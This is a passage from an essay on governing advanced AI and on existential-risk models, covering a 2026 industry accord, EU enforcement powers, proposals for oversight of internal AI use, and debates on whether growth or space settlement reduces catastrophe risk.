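None of these systems existed in late 2026. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. An auditor could look for hidden loyalties, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, but the accord can't force a company to fix what the auditor finds. It also leaves out foreign developers, so it falls far short of the power Bostrom has in mind.

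The United States and China agreed in the same month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios and Reuters. The channel could help if one country mistook an accident for sabotage. But the agreement didn't limit either country's AI or create inspections, so it did nothing to prevent the sudden shift in power that causes war in Fearon's model. Still, the two countries reached it before a crisis on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis forced them to.

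The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand information, test models, order a company to withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are closest to what effective governance requires, because a company can't opt out while selling in Europe. However, the law doesn't cover military AI, and the EU can't control a model that a foreign government keeps for itself. In July, according to The National Law Review, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028.

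Chan and colleagues point to another gap. AI companies first use their most advanced systems internally, and existing reporting laws either cover this use poorly or don't specify what companies must report. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report incidents and standard figures on how much AI research is automated and how fast AI is improving. Independent evaluators could work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear power plants. Governments could also prepare ways to pause particular work in data centres and to check that other countries are keeping to an agreement.

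These proposals would give governments much of the information they need to enforce a treaty, but would not create the treaty or a body to enforce it. They also raise the singleton's problem on a smaller scale. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could misuse its powers to slow every company except one it favours. The safeguards they suggest include telling the public how government AI systems are meant to behave and giving citizens AI tools good enough to detect and challenge abuses.

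Their approach has one large advantage over the High-tech Panopticon: inspectors would watch companies and their data centres instead of everyone. But inspecting companies would no longer be enough if a dangerous model, such as one that could help design a deadly disease, could run on an ordinary computer. Governments could still monitor suppliers of genetic material and laboratory equipment, which would intrude far less on private life than watching everyone who owned a computer.

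## Does the danger fall once the transition is over?

A dangerous transition would be easier to accept if lasting safety followed it. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined civilisations on many worlds that discover science, quickly gain the power to destroy themselves, then either learn restraint or perish. He called this stage the "time of perils". The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that if people act wisely over the next few centuries, humanity will survive the most dangerous period in its history. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six. He attributed almost all of this risk to human activity, and put the risk from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes at one in 10,000.

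If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have only a 16% chance of lasting another thousand years. A long future is therefore likely only if the danger falls soon.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad, who also disputes the intelligence explosion, argues in *High risk, low reward* that supporters of this view have given little reason to expect the danger to fall. They think the danger is high now because new technology can destroy so much. Future technology will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests the danger will keep rising.

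The dangerous period would also have to be short. If the risk is 20% a century, humanity has a 64% chance of getting through two centuries, an 11% chance of getting through ten and about a one in 70,000 chance of getting through fifty. The risk afterwards would have to be very low too. With a permanent risk of 1% a century, humanity would last about 99 more centuries on average, compared with about 999 at 0.1%.

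Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, and Ord lists virtues it could acquire as a whole, such as patience and unity. Thorstad finds this too vague to explain a large and rapid fall in risk. If all countries united, their government would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction as a country with a twentieth of the world's people has now, and he thinks the risk has to fall by far more than that. He also doubts that voters would accept a government much more patient than they are.

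The calculation about unity leaves out arms races. A united world would have no rivals to build weapons against, which could greatly reduce the danger even if people cared no more about extinction than before. Thorstad also sets aside the possibility of AI ending the dangerous period, for example by putting a single power in charge of preventing disasters. People who expect a Singularity often have this route in mind, although it risks permanent tyranny. His objections are good reasons not to assume that the danger will fall, but they don't rule it out.

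### Danger per year and danger per invention

To survive a period, humanity has to survive each of its years in turn, so the chance of survival is the product

$$S = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_T)$$

where $h_1$ is the hazard rate, or chance of catastrophe, in the first year, $h_2$ the rate in the second, and so on. If the rate always stays above some fixed level, the chance of survival eventually shrinks towards zero, however low that level is. If the rate falls fast enough, the chance of survival settles at a positive number. For example, a risk of 10% this century that halved every century afterwards would leave about an 81% chance that the catastrophe never happens. A permanent risk of 10% a century would leave a 35% chance of surviving a thousand years and almost no chance of surviving ten thousand.

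Suppose humanity needs fifty years to get from today's technology to a safe stage, and the hazard rate is 1% a year. The chance of survival is $0.99^{50}$, or 60.5%. The effect of a tenfold speed-up depends on where the danger comes from.

If the danger comes from the time spent at a dangerous stage, only five dangerous years remain, and the chance of survival rises from 60.5% to 95.1%. If the danger comes from fifty inventions that each carry a 1% risk, all fifty still arrive and the chance of survival stays at 60.5%. If rushing raises the risk of each invention to 1.5%, the chance of survival falls to 47%.

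Many technologies carry both kinds of danger. An engineered virus might escape while researchers are first making it, which is a danger of inventing it. Once other people know how to make it, the danger continues every year until there is good protection.

### Can growth buy safety?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with danger per year. They assume that the hazard rate $\delta$ depends only on the level of technology $A$, that it never reaches zero, and that technology keeps advancing without limit. Adding up the hazard rate over all future time gives the cumulative risk $X$, and the chance of surviving for ever is $e^{-X}$. They then add up the risk by level of technology instead of by year:

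$$X = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot{A}}\,dA$$

Here $A_0$ is today's technology and $\dot{A}$ is the speed of progress, so $1/\dot{A}$ is the time spent at each level of technology, which faster progress shortens. If $X$ is finite, acceleration therefore improves the chance of survival, even if it makes the next few years more dangerous. If $X$ is infinite, catastrophe is certain at the current pace, so acceleration can't make it more likely, although it might make it happen sooner.

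Stopping progress forever is fatal in this model because the hazard rate never falls. A reader in a forum discussion of an earlier draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, doubted that the danger would stay constant if growth stopped, since no new dangerous technologies would arrive. This objection is fair for dangers from new inventions, but existing nuclear weapons would remain.

The result also holds only if everything that affects the danger speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve over time at a pace that doesn't depend on how fast technology advances. The hazard rate is $A_t/(1+t)^2$, where $A_t$ is the level of technology and $t$ is time. If technology grows like $(1+t)^{0.5}$, the chance of surviving forever is about 14%. If it grows like $(1+t)^{1.5}$, the chance is zero. A technology explosion could resemble this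 case if treaties and clinical trials don't speed up along with research.

To explain why the danger might fall at all, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up consumption for safety, for example by banning a risky process or paying for early detection of pandemics. If people consume a share $x$ of what they could, the hazard rate is

$$\delta = \bar{\delta}A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}$$

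where $\bar{\delta}$ is a constant, $\alpha$ measures how much better technology raises the danger, and $\beta$ measures how much restraint lowers it. They assume that $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$. This means that a society could always become safer by keeping its consumption fixed and spending all its new wealth on safety.

As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. The planner therefore gives up a growing share of consumption, and the hazard rate rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that some economists have proposed for pollution.

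In this model, humanity can survive for ever only if each doubling of consumption adds less wellbeing than the one before. This happens when $\gamma$, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is greater than 1. In a simulation by Trammell and Aschenbrenner with $\gamma$ at 1.5 and a hazard rate of 0.1% a year today, the rate rises for about another 25 years before falling, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving for ever. In the very long run, the hazard rate falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve.

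In the same simulation, leaping ten years ahead raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Several of the simulation's numbers are illustrative, so this is not a forecast. A risk of just over 1% from the leap itself would cancel the benefit.

The hopeful conclusion depends on $\beta$ being larger than $\alpha$, and on someone choosing the right amount of safety for the whole world. Aschenbrenner warned in his 2020 draft that catastrophe might be unavoidable if the danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and research brings rapidly diminishing returns. Thorstad objects that real governments will spend too little on safety, because each country pays the full cost of its own precautions but receives only part of the benefit. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that countries may also keep building dangerous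 weapons for fear of being conquered, however rich they become. Fearon's model of preventive war supports this argument, since a rich state can still fear a sudden loss of power.

### When progress itself is dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider danger that comes from making new discoveries, as in Bostrom's urn. They multiply the hazard rate by the speed of progress raised to a power, $\zeta$ (zeta). Progress that is ten times faster then multiplies the danger in each year by $10^{\zeta}$, but there are only a tenth as many years. For the fifty-year example, this gives:

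| $\zeta$ | What it means | Chance of survival after a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Danger depends only on time spent | 95.1% |
| 0.5 | Faster progress makes each invention less risky | about 85% |
| 1 | Each invention has a fixed risk | 60.5% |
| 1.18 | Haste makes each invention about 1.5 times as risky | about 47% |
| 2 | Haste makes each invention ten times as risky | less than 1% |

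Nobody has measured $\zeta$, and it probably differs between technologies. In a January 2025 presentation of the work, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) said that acceleration has an ambiguous effect on this kind of danger. Acceleration can lower the total risk even when $\zeta$ is above 1, because a planner who expects faster growth has a more valuable future to protect and so takes more care now.

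The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the rate of technological growth with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth brings both more consumption and less risk. This is a good argument against stopping technology altogether, but much weaker support for a technology explosion, since a tenfold speed-up could easily exceed the safest rate.

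### How much risk is growth worth?

Even if growth increases the danger, people might accept some risk for its benefits. The economist Charles Jones models this choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He assumes that AI raises economic growth to a rate $g$ of 10% a year, and that each year of using it carries a risk $\delta$ of human extinction. In the model, society decides how many years to use AI. Once it stops, consumption stays at the level reached and AI poses no further danger.

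Using AI for another year is worthwhile while the expected loss of life is worth less than the extra growth. Society should therefore stop when consumption reaches the level $c^*$ at which

$$v(c^*) = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

Here $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and annual consumption is around $40,000 a person.

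If the risk is 1% a year, the expected loss from another year is worth 6% of consumption and the gain is 10%, so society should start using AI. If the risk is 2%, the loss is worth 12%, so it should never start. With a 1% risk, society should stop once people are rich enough for $v$ to reach 10. How long that takes depends on $\gamma$:

| $\gamma$ | Years of using AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
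|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

This result depends on how much people value extra consumption. When $\gamma$ is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit that no amount of wealth can exceed, so great riches don't justify a large gamble. In the model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), a planner with $\gamma$ above 1 likewise accepts little risk of extinction, however much growth it could gain.

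Jones finds one important exception. If AI also leads to much longer lives, people might reasonably accept a large risk, because the benefit and the danger are both measured in years of life. For example, someone with 40 years left who could have 80 instead would break even at a 50% risk of immediate death, counting only expected years. This supports More's complaint that delay leads to deaths. But the argument assumes people must take the risk now to live longer, when slower research might produce the same treatments later with less danger.

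Jones assumes that stopping development is safe, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that it is eventually fatal. Suppose existing technology poses a 0.1% risk to human survival each year. AI could remove this danger after ten years of development, but each of those years carries a 1% risk. The total risk from developing AI is then about 9.6%, almost the same as from living with the existing danger for a century. If survival is all that matters, developing AI is worthwhile only if the existing danger would otherwise last more than about a century.

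Suppose instead that people first spend five years on safety research, which halves the yearly risk from developing AI. The total risk, including five more years of the existing danger, falls to about 5.4%. Neither model includes this option, though Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that differential technological development may reduce the risk more than changing the speed of all research.

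### Would spreading into space make civilisation safer?

Sagan thought that every civilisation would have to settle other worlds to survive. If five worlds each faced an independent 20% risk of destruction, the chance of losing all five would be only about 0.03%. Thorstad accepts that settling other worlds would help against natural disasters, but those make up very little of the danger in Ord's estimates. He doubts that nearby colonies would help much against an engineered disease or a hostile AI, which could reach Mars as well as the Earth. Settlements many light years apart might have years to prepare for a danger that started elsewhere, but building a civilisation on that scale would take many thousands of years.

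The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expanding into space would increase the risk of extinction. One of his concerns is that people who can steer an asteroid away from the Earth can also steer one towards it. Large impacts are so rare that even a small chance of deliberate misuse could outweigh the protection.

The philosopher Émile Torres extended the pessimistic case to distant stars in *Space colonization and suffering risks* (2018). Settlers might change their bodies and values until they were effectively different species with little reason to trust one another. No central government could keep the peace over such distances. A colony would wait 200 years for a reply from another colony 100 light years away. Each would have to judge the other's weapons from information at least a century old, which would make Fearon's commitment problem much worse.

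The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that this picture is largely flawed and unpersuasive. He feared that people would take it too seriously and delay or prevent a good future in space. Distance would remove many motives for war, since each colony would have its own star for energy and conquering another colony would take at least decades. Torres's argument is strongest if one colony could destroy another without warning, because fear alone would then be a reason to attack.

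### Dangers that cross interstellar distances

Some dangers might spread as widely as civilisation does. Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) lists several. Self-copying machines could travel from star to star and destroy any life they found. Strange matter, a hypothetical substance, might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. Vacuum decay, also hypothetical, would change space to a more stable state and create a bubble of destruction that spread at the speed of light.

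Stone, a doctoral student, gives his guesses about these dangers. He is certain that self-copying machines are possible and thinks there is a 75% chance that they could end a civilisation spread across the galaxy. He gives vacuum decay a 50% chance of being possible and is certain that it would be fatal. He gives strange matter a 20% chance of being possible and, if it is, an 80% chance of being fatal. If these guesses are independent, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of the three dangers is both possible and fatal.

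More settlements would then mean more places where a catastrophe could start. Suppose there are a million settled star systems, and each has a one in a billion chance per century of starting a disaster that destroys them all. The total risk is 0.1% per century, or about 63% over 100,000 years. Stone concludes that such a disaster is effectively certain given enough time.

That conclusion holds only if the risk never falls towards zero, and whether it does is also the main issue in the debate about the time of perils. If settlers became safer quickly enough, the total risk could stay limited over all time. A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* objected that most of the dangers Stone lists either have a defence or depend on doubtful physics. Stone expects that, at the limits of technology, attackers will overcome any defence, which is a much stronger claim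 than Garfinkel and Dafoe's models support.

Stone wants to ban interstellar travel until there is a system of government that can spread with the settlers, detect every dangerous activity and stop it. He admits this sounds authoritarian and might require a superintelligent AI. Forecasters he cites expect the first interstellar mission around 2248, but a technology explosion could bring it forward a lot and leave far less time to agree on rules. The first launch might not be irreversible, since later, faster ships could overtake the early ones.

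### Suffering on a larger scale

Survival would not guarantee a good future. Torres fears that wars between colonies could cause far more suffering than anything in history, and Ćirković agrees that any long-term strategy for space should take such risks into account. Suffering on that scale could also come from a tyranny that spread to many worlds, or from people creating vast numbers of conscious computer minds and treating them badly.

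Suppose 1% of people live in misery. On an Earth of eight billion, that is 80 million. In a civilisation a thousand times larger, it would be 80 billion, ten times today's population. Each person's risk would be the same and 99% of people would still escape misery, which is why many people would judge the larger civilisation better overall.

Stone considers a civilisation trapped in such suffering the worst possible outcome, and thinks its destruction might sometimes be preferable. He also thinks that if someone deliberately destroyed a galactic civilisation, the most likely reason would be to end suffering. People who prioritise preventing extreme suffering could therefore oppose settling space even if it made extinction less likely.
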